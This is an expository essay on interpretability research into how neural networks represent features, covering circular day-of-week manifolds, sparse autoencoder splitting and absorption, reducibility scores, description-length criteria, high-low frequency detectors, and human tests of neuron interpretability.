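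This first circle came from a map fitted to the correct days, so it might partly reflect the fitting. The researchers repeated the test in the plane the autoencoder had found. The average at layer 8 was −2.01, a slightly weaker effect. But when they used the layer 8 circles on layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave −2.32, while the fitted circle had no effect (0.03). The autoencoder's plane is therefore probably closer to something stable in the model.

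The researchers also tested points that never occur in normal use, at 100 angles and at distances from 0 to twice the radius. In Mistral's layer 5, the answer depended mainly on the angle. This fits Olah's account, in which distance from zero represents intensity and angle represents meaning. Together, the experiments are good evidence that both models use the circle for this task. But the researchers averaged out the rest of the layer, so the models may also normally use information about the day from outside the circle.

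### One manifold or many rays?

One could describe the same results without a vector-valued feature by saying that the model has seven ordinary features, one for each day, whose directions happen to lie around a circle. Olah points out that a manifold that satisfies his conditions is always a collection of rays, each of which behaves like a one-dimensional feature with a fixed meaning. A researcher who probes for "Tuesday" will still find a direction. A true circle differs from a set of seven features because it has infinitely many rays and there is no reason to prefer some over others.

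He proposed testing for continuity. If the model represents "midnight on Tuesday" by a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that favours a single continuous feature. Engels and colleagues tried something similar in Mistral, with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The representation of the early phrase moved along the circle towards Sunday, and that of the late phrase moved towards Tuesday.

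The result supports the circle, but seven separate features can also explain it. If "very late on Monday" activates Monday strongly and Tuesday weakly, the sum also lies between the two days. The two accounts predict almost the same point, because neighbouring days are 51° apart and an equal mixture of two of them on a circle of radius 1 lies 0.90 from the centre. The bare names of the days do not distinguish the accounts either, because they lie only at the corners of a heptagon.

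*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in text of fixed width, which requires counting the characters in each line. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of its variation. The count therefore does not lie along a single direction, even though a linear probe could predict it with an $R^2$ of 0.985.

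Using a relative of the sparse autoencoder, Gurnee and colleagues also found ten latents for the count. For example, one fired when the count was between about 35 and 55 characters, and another when it was between about 45 and 65. The ranges overlapped much like those of curve detectors tuned to neighbouring orientations. Rebuilding the activations from these ten latents gave nearly the same curve, with slight kinks where each latent was strongest. As points on the curve got farther apart, their similarity fell below zero and then rose again, as in the example with two waves. When the researchers replaced the model's count in the six dimensions with a different count, the model broke the line in a different place.

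Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the count can be correctly described both as a family of ten latents and as a single curved manifold. They choose whichever description is more useful for a given purpose. The latents were the better place to start, since earlier attempts with probes had failed partly because the researchers were probing for the wrong quantities. The curve made it much easier to describe the step that detects when the line is nearly full. In this step, parts of the model rotate the curve for the current count until it lines up with the curve for the line width at a certain offset. Describing the same step with latents involves a large number of separate interactions, and the researchers call this added complexity a "complexity tax".

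The many-rays view has more trouble explaining why there should be ten latents rather than five or fifty, because the number often depends on the autoencoder. Suppose an autoencoder may use only one latent at a time to rebuild a point on a circle of radius 1. With eight evenly spaced latents, the nearest one can be 22.5° away, which leaves an error of up to 0.38. With 36 latents, the error is at most 0.09. A larger autoencoder can therefore reduce its error by dividing the same circle among more latents. Gorton's many curve latents could be an artefact of the autoencoder in this way.

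Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which an autoencoder can represent a manifold:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of latents spans the space containing the manifold, and the same group is active at every point on it.
- **Shattering:** each latent covers its own region, and latents for different regions are rarely active together.
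- **Dilution:** many latents with overlapping regions are active, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

Researchers trained five types of autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and measured how many latents it took to rebuild manifolds for concepts such as days, colours and temperatures. Capturing a manifold would take about as many latents as the dimensions it occupies. The autoencoders needed many more, so the researchers concluded that current autoencoders mostly dilute manifolds, spreading each one across many latents. In the manifold for calendar years, many latents tracked the last digit and became active once every ten years, while others tracked the decade. Someone who looked at only one last-digit latent might label it "years ending in 7" and miss that it belongs to a representation of time.

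This would explain why two autoencoders trained on the same model often find different latents, since they could cut the same circle in different places. It would also explain why strengthening one latent may have little effect or an odd one, since doing so would push the activations away from the curve instead of along it. Bhalla and colleagues also moved activations gradually from one value to the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. The changes were also predictable from the values on either side, which is stronger evidence than smoothness alone, because a network's output changes continuously along any path.

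The same work casts some doubt on the method first used to find the day and month circles. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping latents that belong to the same manifold. Grouping by similarity of direction, as Engels and colleagues had done, failed to separate the latents for days, colours and temperatures. Methods based on which latents tend to be active together, or tend not to be, did better. This suggests that a search by direction will miss some manifolds, though the comparison used only three latents for each concept and doesn't show that grouping by direction always fails.

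The many-rays view is most convincing where the rays are not interchangeable. For example, InceptionV1's curve neurons make some orientations special, whereas no orientation is special on a perfect circle. Olah allows for this possibility by asking whether a manifold has a privileged basis of one-dimensional features. There is much less reason to call each ray a feature of the network if the rays are just the latents of one autoencoder and another autoencoder would have latents in different directions.

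### Manifolds in recent image models

The newer evidence from image models comes largely from vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and represent each patch by a vector. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled photographs. They first described its last layer in the usual way, with a sparse autoencoder of 32,000 latents, and then looked for patterns the autoencoder did not explain.

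Some pairs of latents pointed in almost exactly opposite directions. One pair represented white and black shirts, and another represented vertical and horizontal lines. A latent can't be negative, so the autoencoder needs two latents to represent one axis with opposite ends. The pair for lines could also be two pieces of a circle, because line orientation repeats every 180°, so vertical and horizontal would be opposite points on a circle of orientations.

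A patch's position in the image was a clearer case of a feature with several dimensions. In the early layers, the directions for different positions filled many dimensions, and a linear probe could read each patch's exact position. By the last layers, the directions had collapsed onto a plane, as one would expect for a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. The patches of a single image also formed smooth, low-dimensional shapes, which remained after the researchers removed the position information.

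They proposed an explanation that departs from rays altogether, the Minkowski representation hypothesis. It takes the activation vector of each patch to be a sum of a few mixtures, with each mixture drawn from its own set of typical examples, or archetypes. A patch might combine a point near "rabbit" in a region for animals with a point near "brown" in a region for colours. Within each mixture, the weights are positive and add up to 1:

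$$a(x) = \sum_{i} \sum_{j} z_{ij}\,A_{ij}, \qquad z_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j} z_{ij} = 1$$

Here $i$ runs over the few regions in use and $A_{ij}$ is the $j$th archetype of region $i$. Under this hypothesis, features still combine by addition, but scaling a vector no longer represents a feature's intensity. Because the weights must add up to 1, no activation can represent a rabbit more strongly than the rabbit archetype does, and a researcher who keeps pushing activations in the rabbit direction will eventually leave the region where they are meaningful.

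The design of a transformer makes this plausible. Each attention head, which moves information between patches, outputs a mixture with weights of this kind, and the layer adds the outputs of its heads. The evidence from DINOv2 is less decisive. Straight lines between the vectors of two patches soon left the region where real activations lie, while paths through neighbouring patches stayed inside it. A curved manifold would produce the same result, since a straight line between two points on a circle also leaves the circle. Ten archetypes per image rebuilt the activations about as well as the autoencoder did, but the task is easier when each image has its own archetypes than when all images share one set of latents. The researchers call their results compatible evidence, not proof.

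*Structuring Sparsity*, by a team with several of the same members, also studies curved manifolds. Fel and colleagues first tested their method of grouping directions into blocks on artificial data made by adding up known circles, spheres and other shapes. Single blocks recovered between 93% and 97% of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The artificial data followed the method's own assumptions, so the method works when those assumptions hold, but the experiment did not test whether they hold in real networks.

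Results from DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, are more informative. When the researchers allowed each block up to 16 dimensions, the average block used only about three. At the same accuracy, blocks with two to four dimensions also gave a shorter total description of the activations than single directions did. The description length includes every extra number that a block uses, so adding dimensions does not automatically shorten it.

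They tested two of the blocks on rendered images in which they controlled the lighting. They moved an artificial sun around and above twelve three-dimensional models, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot. The activity of one block followed the amount of sunlight reaching the object at every height of the sun, and the activity of another followed the amount of shadow. This held for all twelve objects, so the blocks represent the lighting rather than a particular object. This is stronger evidence than a collection of suggestive photographs because the researchers knew the true value in every image, but they did not test whether DINOv3 uses these blocks.

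They ran an intervention on the image generator SDXL. They asked it for a picture of a pretzel, a hat or a cup of coffee, and moved the activations to different points within the matching block. The pictures changed but still showed the requested object, and nearby points gave similar pictures. Steps in a straight line across the block did not correspond to single nameable properties.

Other blocks are harder to interpret as single features. One block in DINOv3 covers both cabbages and cauliflowers, and images generated for points along a path through it change smoothly from leaves to florets. Another covers a rabbit's face, with the nose in one region and the eyes in another. Unlike the orientations of a curve, a nose and an eye are not two values of one obvious property, and an image of a rabbit normally contains both. Sharing a low-dimensional block does not by itself make them one feature.

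## One feature or several? Rules for splitting and merging

An obvious rule for telling one feature from several is that a real feature has no simpler parts. To apply it, we have to define a part, which Engels and colleagues do using the distribution of a feature's values over the inputs on which it is active.

### Reducible features

Take a feature $f$ that gives each input two or more numbers. Rotate its coordinates, shift them by a constant, and cut the list of numbers into two shorter lists, $a$ and $b$. Engels and colleagues call the feature reducible if some rotation and shift make it one of these:

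- **Separable:** $a$ and $b$ are statistically independent, so $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$.
- **A mixture:** for some share of the inputs, $b$ is exactly zero and only $a$ can vary, and the other inputs have values that never occur in this first group.

Their example of a separable feature is the latitude and longitude of place names. The two numbers always occur together, but knowing one is little help in predicting the other. Their example of a mixture is the breed of a dog, with one coordinate for each breed. A greyhound might be (1, 0, 0), a husky (0, 1, 0) and a poodle (0, 0, 1), so at most one coordinate is nonzero at a time.

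Suppose a feature's values fill a square evenly, with corners at (±1, ±1). The density inside the square is 1/4, which is 1/2 for the first coordinate times 1/2 for the second, so the rule splits the feature into its two coordinates. If we rotate the square by 45°, it stands on one corner, and a point near the top must have a horizontal coordinate close to zero, so the two coordinates are no longer independent. The original axes give the only split into independent parts.

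A circle can't be split into independent coordinates, because knowing $x$ limits $y$ to $\sqrt{1-x^2}$ or $-\sqrt{1-x^2}$, and the same holds after any rotation. If the points are spread evenly around the circle, it is not a mixture either, because a straight line meets the circle in at most two points.

A round Gaussian cloud, with density proportional to $e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2}$, splits into independent parts along any pair of perpendicular axes, because the density is a product of one factor for $x$ and one for $y$, and rotation leaves $x^2+y^2$ unchanged. The rule therefore splits the cloud into two one-dimensional features but doesn't determine which two. If the cloud is longer in one direction than in the other, the only perpendicular axes that give independent parts are its long and short axes.

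The definition allows the axes to rotate but requires them to stay at right angles. Suppose two independent features, each spread evenly over a range, lie along directions 60° apart. Their sums fill a parallelogram, and no rotation makes its coordinates independent, so the definition counts the pair as one irreducible feature. Engels and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by assuming that separate features lie nearly at right angles, but features whose directions are far from perpendicular could still be counted as one.

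### Two scores for real activations

Real activations are noisy and hardly ever meet either condition exactly. Engels and colleagues therefore measure how close a feature comes to meeting them. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations:

$$S(f) = \min I(a; b)$$

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one part reveals about the other. It is zero if they are independent, so a low index means that the feature separates easily. The $\epsilon$-mixture index is

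$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\left(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v \cdot f + c)^2]}\right)$$

In two dimensions, this means placing a narrow band across the plot of values so that it contains as many as possible. The index is the share of values inside the band, and a high index suggests a mixture. *Notes on Geometry Papers*, a web page of reading notes, gives an example with two features that never occur together. If 60% of the inputs use the first feature and 40% use the second, a band along the first feature's axis contains 60% of the values, so the index is about 0.6.

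The days of the week are a harder case than a full circle because they occupy only seven points on it. If the seven days were equally common and sat exactly at the corners of a heptagon, the best band with $\epsilon = 0.1$ would contain two of them. The mixture index would be 2/7, or 0.29, compared with 0.22 for an evenly filled circle. The separability index would be 1.95 bits, and noise around the corners would lower it. The original definition, taken literally, would count these seven points as a mixture because a line through any two of them contains two-sevenths of the values.

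Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 clusters of autoencoder latents from GPT-2, averaging each cluster's scores over several planes. According to *Notes on Geometry Papers*, most clusters had a separability index $S$ below 0.2 and a mixture index $M$ above 0.4. The days of the week had a higher $S$ and a lower $M$ than typical clusters. When the researchers ranked the clusters by $S \times (1 - M)$, the days came 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. When they ranked each cluster by the worse of its ranks on the two indices, the days and years came 8th and 12th, but the months fell to 105th.

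These ranks support treating the days as one feature, but they do not give a cut-off. In tests on artificial data, the researchers judged that a distribution with 17.8% of its values in the band was unlikely to be a mixture, and that one with 25.9% was likely to be. By that standard, the perfect heptagon would count as a mixture. The researchers acknowledge that the degree of reducibility given by the scores may be subjective, and they could not tell whether the other high-scoring clusters were features they had failed to interpret.

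### Wheels and windows

Independence depends on the photographs as well as on the network. Suppose a layer records the strength of wheels and the strength of windows along two perpendicular directions. Both strengths follow a Gaussian distribution with variance 1, and because cars have both, their correlation is 0.8. The independent parts are then

$$\frac{\text{wheels} + \text{windows}}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\text{wheels} - \text{windows}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

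with variances of 1.8 and 0.2. The definition thus breaks the pair into a sum and a difference, the same kind of combination as "cat + car" and "cat − car", which Elhage and colleagues regarded as mixtures of the real features. If we add enough photographs of bicycles and houses to bring the correlation down to zero, every pair of perpendicular axes works equally well, including wheels and windows. The network is the same in both cases. With distributions that are not Gaussian, correlated properties may have no independent split at all and could count as one irreducible feature.

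The circles in language models may also result from correlation. Shi and colleagues cite work by Prieto and others in which compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features produced a circle like the one for the months. A statistical test uses only the resulting circle, so it can't distinguish one feature from twelve that share a plane.

Engels and colleagues considered an alternative definition based on what the network computes. It starts from a subspace that determines the answer to a task, meaning that copying the activations in that subspace from one prompt to another also carries over the answer. The subspace is reducible if it splits into two perpendicular subspaces that each determine the answer and that the rest of the model can process separately, with the outputs added afterwards. This definition requires choosing a task first. They wanted to search for features without doing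 that, so they kept the statistical definition as their main one.

### Eggs and cubes

Even for a network that we understand completely, there can be several correct lists of features. Suppose that a network must name the object in an image, which is always a red egg, a red cube, a blue egg or a blue cube, and that we have twenty images, five of each type. At least three descriptions fit its behaviour:

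| Description | Number of units | Condition for answering "red egg" |
|---|---|---|
| Two properties | 2 | The object is red and egg-shaped |
| Four types of object | 4 | The red-egg unit is active |
| Twenty memorised images | 20 | The image is one of the five of red eggs |

All three give the right answer for every image. The description with two properties looks like the best account of the mechanism if one layer stores colour and shape and the next layer combines them. In that case, the change in the activations from a red egg to a blue egg is the same as the change from a red cube to a blue cube:

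$$a_{\text{blue egg}} - a_{\text{red egg}} = a_{\text{blue cube}} - a_{\text{red cube}}$$

The four-type description doesn't imply this equation, and it could fit the activations better if the network also uses minor clues specific to one type. For example, if blue eggs tend to be furry and the network adds a component for fur, the four vectors no longer lie in one plane. A sparse autoencoder might then reconstruct them more accurately with four latents than with two.

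The reducibility test does not settle whether this is one feature or several, because its result depends on how common each type of object is. If all four types are equally common and sit at the corners of a square, colour and shape are independent and the feature separates into them. If instead 45% of the objects are blue eggs, 45% are red cubes, and the other two types make up 5% each, colour and shape share 0.53 bits of information, while the two diagonals of the square share only 0.47. The diagonals are then the least dependent parts, even if the network still computes colour and shape exactly as before.

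The number of latents grows quickly if each combination of properties gets its own. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, use an example with three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder could have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, while a larger one could have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square" or "red circle". With ten colours and ten shapes, these two schemes would need 20 and 100 latents.

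Colours and shapes seem simpler than coloured shapes, but with "dog" and "greyhound" it is hard to say which is simpler. A greyhound could be a dog with a certain build, or "dog" could be a collective name for greyhounds, huskies and other breeds. Under the definition of reducibility, the answer depends on where the feature is active. If it is active only on dogs, whatever all breeds share is constant and the permitted shift removes it, so only the breeds are left. If it is active on all animals, being a dog is no longer constant and can be one of the parts.

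### Splitting and absorption

Training can lead a sparse autoencoder to learn the nine combinations even if the network stores colour and shape separately. Suppose the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and have length 1. Rebuilding a blue square from two latents, one for each direction, takes an activity of 1 from each, or 2 in total. A single latent that points halfway between them needs an activity of only 1.41. Because training penalises total activity, an autoencoder with enough latents can improve its score by learning the combinations.

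In feature splitting, a larger autoencoder replaces one latent with several narrower ones. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* by having the language model Gemma 2 2B name the first letter of a word, a task with clear right answers. In one autoencoder, "starts with L" had split into one latent for capital L and another for lowercase l. They regard this kind of splitting as fairly harmless because both latents are easy to find and either level of detail may be useful.

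But splitting does not show that the data have finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and others with artificial data drawn from two round clusters in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity penalties, a randomly constructed autoencoder with 1,000 latents did better on the combined measure of accuracy and sparsity than the best possible autoencoder with two latents.

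Chanin and colleagues also found a more troublesome effect, which they call feature absorption. It arises when one feature implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". One latent seemed to detect words beginning with S, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short", although the model could spell the word. Instead, a second latent specific to "short" fired, and its direction contained a small component of "starts with S".

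To check that this component mattered, the researchers switched latents off one at a time and measured how strongly the model preferred the correct letter to the others. Shi and colleagues report that switching off the "short" latent lowered this preference by more than 6 logits, while no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the latent before switching the latent off, the effect was no longer significant. This is strong evidence that the "short" latent had taken over the information about the first letter.

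They reproduced the effect with four artificial features and an autoencoder with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. They then changed the data so that the first feature was present in 25% of cases and the second in 5%, always together with the first. The first latent stopped firing whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's direction became the sum of both features.

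Absorption happens because it lowers the penalty. With one latent for each feature, the average activity for these two is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. After absorption, the first latent fires in only 20% of cases, and the second fires in 5% with a strength of 1.41, so the average is 0.20 + 0.07 = 0.27. Both solutions reconstruct the activations equally well, so the training objective does not penalize the gap in the first latent. An autoencoder for an image network could similarly learn a "dog" latent that does not fire on greyhounds.

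Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. The average rate reached about 35% in some, and was higher in larger and sparser autoencoders. They consider their measure conservative because it counts only cases where the main latent does not activate at all and a single other latent takes its place. However, Shi and colleagues point out that the measure depends on thresholds set by hand, has no estimate of false positives, and covers only the spelling task.

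Smaller autoencoders don't solve the problem. Shi and colleagues cite later work by Chanin and others showing that an autoencoder with too few latents merges correlated features, because using one latent for both gives a smaller error than leaving one out. Shi and colleagues add that a merged latent is a mistake only if the network represents the features separately. If the network has merged wheels and windows, a single latent for both could describe it accurately.

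### Is there one correct list?

Leask and colleagues asked whether autoencoders find canonical units, their term for a unique and complete list of units that are atomic, meaning they have no simpler parts. They compared eight autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 latents, trained on the same layer of GPT-2.

To test for completeness, they moved latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some had no close counterpart there. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the one with 768 had nothing similar. Adding all such latents to the smaller autoencoder lowered its error by almost 10%, so it had been missing information. Other latents from the larger autoencoder resembled latents in the smaller one and could replace them. Some of these resembled several at once, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble those for "blue" and "square".

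To look for simpler parts, the researchers trained a second autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of a larger autoencoder's 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 units and used about four to rebuild each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into units for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's units, a language model picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The units also resembled the latents of ordinary autoencoders of similar size.

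The results are good evidence that no single autoencoder size gives a complete list of simple units. Random variation in training is unlikely to explain them, since two autoencoders of the same size had close matches for 94% of their latents. The results are weaker evidence about the parts of GPT-2 itself. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, and the rest may include what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Shi and colleagues note that the meta-SAE analysis decomposed the autoencoder's weights without testing activations or interventions. GPT-2 could therefore use "Einstein" as a single unit even though the autoencoder's direction for Einstein has recognisable components.

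### The shortest description

Perhaps the best list is the one that describes the activations most briefly. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an autoencoder as a code for sending activations to someone else. For each input, the sender must state which latents are active and how strongly. If $L_0$ latents are active out of $D$, and each strength takes $B$ bits, the length is at most about

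$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

A typical autoencoder for GPT-2 has 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active at a time. Each active latent takes 14.6 bits to identify and 7 bits for its strength, so the description takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly takes 768 × 7 = 5,376 bits. A third option is to have a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one is ever active. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, but they appear to have multiplied two numbers that their formula adds, and the correct figure is about 2,006. The ordinary autoencoder still has the shortest description, although it is also the only one of the three that loses information.

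They tried the criterion on handwritten digits, comparing autoencoders that rebuilt the images equally well. Autoencoders with few latents, many active at once, learned small fragments of digits, while those with many latents and very few active learned nearly whole digits. An autoencoder between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents represented strokes that several digits share. Most people would probably choose strokes too, which is encouraging, but this is the only trained example in the paper.

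The criterion also gives a rule for when two correlated properties deserve a joint unit. Suppose wheels appear in 10% of images and so do windows. One code uses two units, "wheels" and "windows". Another uses three that never occur together: "both", "wheels only" and "windows only". The three-unit code always has fewer active units on average, but it isn't always shorter:

| Images with both | Two units | Three units |
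|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.94 bits | 0.95 bits |
| 8% (strongly correlated) | 0.94 bits | 0.69 bits |

A joint unit is therefore worthwhile only if the two properties occur together often enough. This rule is more sensible than always preferring the sparser code, though its result still depends on which photographs are used.

When one concept is a specific case of another, such as "bird" and "animal", Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a hierarchical code. It records whether the general concept is present and, only if it is, whether the specific one is too. They show that this code is always shorter than one with separate units for birds and for other animals. The hierarchical code would also remove the pressure toward absorption, because "animal" stays active when the animal is a bird.

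However, the method can favour combinations even when colour and shape vary independently. Suppose each image shows an object with one of three colours and one of three shapes, and all nine combinations are equally common. If the code treats each unit separately, six units (one for each colour and shape) take 5.5 bits per image, while nine units (one for each combination) take 4.5. The sender must also transmit the list of directions once, and this list is shorter for the six units. In a layer like GPT-2's, three extra directions take about 16,000 bits, so the nine units give a shorter total description after roughly 16,000 images. A code that used the fact that an object has only one colour and one shape would take 3.2 bits per image with either set of units, so the six units would keep their small advantage however many images there were. The shortest description thus depends on which codes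 one allows and sometimes on the amount of data.

Ayonrinde and colleagues favor short codes, but a very short code could be impossible to read, so they also require that people can understand each unit separately and add up the explanations. The combined criterion still applies only to the activations, not to what later layers do with them.

### Choosing a division for a purpose

Leask and colleagues recommend trying autoencoders of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. In their tests, no size was best for everything. The effect of size on classifying texts with a single latent varied across eight datasets, and larger autoencoders tended to do worse at removing one concept without damaging others.

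The same advice makes sense for the eggs and cubes. Someone checking that the network handles every kind of object correctly can use the four types, testing a few images of each and confirming that the network treats all images of one type alike. Someone checking whether it has memorised a particular photograph needs a unit for that photograph. Colour and shape are more useful for explaining how the network would respond to a green egg, because neither the four types nor the twenty images include one.

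Some divisions are still better than others, because descriptions that fit the twenty images equally well can imply different results when someone alters the activations. Suppose a researcher subtracts the activations for a red cube from those for a blue cube and adds the result to the activations for a red egg. The network should answer "blue egg" if it stores colour and shape separately, but there is no reason to expect that answer if it stores four unrelated vectors.

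## Must a feature be something people can understand?

Most of the candidate features discussed so far, such as curves, wheels and days of the week, have descriptions that anyone can follow. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as the presence in the input of a concept that people can understand. For functions, this could mean that $f$ is a feature only if some description lets a person work out $f(x)$, at least roughly, for inputs they have not seen.

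Requiring a feature to be understandable rules out nearly all arbitrary functions. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives $10^{40}$ strings of ten words, most of them nonsense, while there are more than $10^{350{,}000}$ binary functions on the photographs used to train InceptionV1. Short descriptions can therefore pick out only a tiny share of these functions. Some short descriptions also fail the requirement. For example, "photographs 2, 3, 11 and 17" doesn't define the function's value on a new photograph. But the requirement still allows some mixtures, because "a cat face, a car front or cat legs" is easy to understand and works for new photographs. To exclude that function, the definition has to require a single concept, and it is hard to define what counts as one.

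Understandable features also make explanations usable. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that can't be considered separately. If each neuron had one meaning, a researcher could read the weight as a statement such as "windows are evidence for a car".

### Objections to the definition

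Elhage and colleagues rejected the definition because a network may learn something that people do not yet know. Their example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. If it learned a chemical structure that matters for protein folding, people might not understand the structure at first, but it would be odd to deny that the network had learned a feature. A defender could reply that people need only be able to understand a feature eventually, but then nobody could reject a candidate just because it makes no sense today. If the definition requires people to understand the feature now, a network could gain a feature without any change to its weights, because a chemist published a paper that explained the structure.

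Some variables also make sense only as part of a procedure. A program that repeats a step ten times may keep a counter, which is 3 after the third step whatever the input was, so it describes nothing about the input. Other counters vary with the input but are still hard to describe in terms of it. Euclid's method finds the largest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly dividing and keeping the remainder. It takes three divisions for 48 and 18 but five for 48 and 17. Someone who saw only the pairs of numbers and their counts would struggle to find the pattern without knowing the method. If a network contains variables like this, a researcher who looks only at the inputs that activate them may wrongly dismiss them as meaningless.

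People can also make the opposite mistake and see a meaning that is not there. Suppose a viewer can notice 200 common properties, such as an outdoor setting or a patch of blue, and each occurs in 60% of photographs. The chance that nine random photographs all share a given property is $0.6^9$, or about 1%, so on average they will share two of the 200. A viewer who believes that the nine photographs activate the same neuron could mistake either property for the neuron's meaning.

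### High-low frequency detectors

A family of neurons in InceptionV1 shows how a feature can go from obscure to understandable. In layer mixed3a, researchers unexpectedly found fifteen neurons that respond when spatial frequencies are high in one half of an image patch and low in the other. Spatial frequency measures how rapidly an image varies from point to point. Fur and small print have high frequencies, while a clear sky or a blurred background has low ones. Olah and colleagues write that these neurons confused them at first but in retrospect are "simple and elegant".

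*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes photographs that strongly activate one of these neurons, including photographs of a microphone's latticework and the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head, each against a blurred background. The researchers also drew artificial images with a different frequency on each side, and varied the orientation and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each neuron responded most strongly to a limited range of orientations, and together the neurons covered all 360 degrees.

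The weights explain how the detectors work. An earlier layer has one group of neurons that respond to high-frequency textures and another that respond to low-frequency ones, mostly regardless of orientation. All the detectors use the same two groups in different spatial arrangements. If $H$ and $L$ are the activity of the high- and low-frequency groups on each side, a simplified detector for a smooth left side and a textured right side computes

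$$\max(0,\; L_{\text{left}} - L_{\text{right}} + H_{\text{right}} - H_{\text{left}})$$

When the left side is smooth ($L = 1$, $H = 0$) and the right side is textured ($L = 0$, $H = 1$), the activation is 2. If both sides are smooth or both are textured, the terms cancel and the activation is 0. The mirror image gives −2 before the ReLU, which turns it into 0.

High-low frequency detectors help to find the boundaries of objects because a camera focuses on one distance at a time, so a change from sharp texture to blur often marks where one object ends and something nearer or farther away begins. Edges alone may not be enough to find a boundary. The edges between the feathers on a hummingbird's head, for example, may be as strong as the head's outline. Of the twenty neurons in the next layer most strongly connected to the detectors, eight help to detect boundaries. One of these, for vertical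 boundaries, combines changes in frequency with edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines, and responds in roughly the same way whichever side is blurred. The high-low frequency detectors are not boundary detectors themselves, because they also fire where the texture changes within one object, such as between the brushed metal of an MP3 player and its shiny screen.

The fifteen neurons computed the same function before and after anyone understood it, so it would be strange to say that they became feature detectors only when researchers worked them out. Their example also gives some reason to hope that other obscure neurons can be understood. But this was a fairly easy case, because the description needs only familiar ideas such as texture and blur, and photographers already had a word, bokeh, for the look of an out-of-focus background. A discovery in protein chemistry might not be explainable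 in familiar ideas. The published examples are also a biased sample, since researchers write articles about the neurons they understand.

### Testing people's understanding

A fairer estimate comes from choosing neurons at random and testing whether people can predict their activations. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) did this for 767 neurons in nine image networks. Participants saw nine images that activated a neuron most strongly and nine that activated it least. They then saw two new images, one from each end of the range, and chose the one they thought activated the neuron more strongly. About 30 people judged each neuron.

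When the examples were photographs, participants were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If people answer correctly whenever they understand a neuron and guess otherwise, they understood the neuron in about 60% of cases. Larger networks and networks trained on more images were no easier to understand, and none was easier than InceptionV1. Generated images (feature visualisations) helped less than photographs in every network where the researchers tried them.

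Zimmermann and colleagues made the task as easy as possible by using the most extreme images in the dataset. In two of the networks, they also tried test images from around the 99th percentile of activations. Even with these strongly activating images, scores dropped sharply, and with generated examples they were close to chance. People who can recognise the images that activate a neuron most may therefore have little idea how it responds to others.

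Even scores on the easy task overstate how much people understand. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task for two of the networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, but replaced the nine strongest examples with images from the middle of the range, which carry almost no information about what the neuron detects. Participants still scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, probably because they could eliminate the test image that looked like the nine weakest examples. ResNet-50 had the higher score in the original experiment, 83% to 80%, but that is only 23 points above its new baseline, compared with more than 26 for ViT-B/32.

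Colin and colleagues designed two tasks without this shortcut and used them on sparse autoencoder latents from six vision transformers. In one, participants clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the latent to be active. In the other, they described the latent in their own words and rated their confidence. The results for the five networks of the same size were:

| Network | Training | Location score (chance = 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
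|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images with captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although they were worst at locating its latents and agreed least about what those latents represented. This supports the worry about seeing meanings that are not there, since a researcher's feeling of understanding a latent is poor evidence that they understand it.

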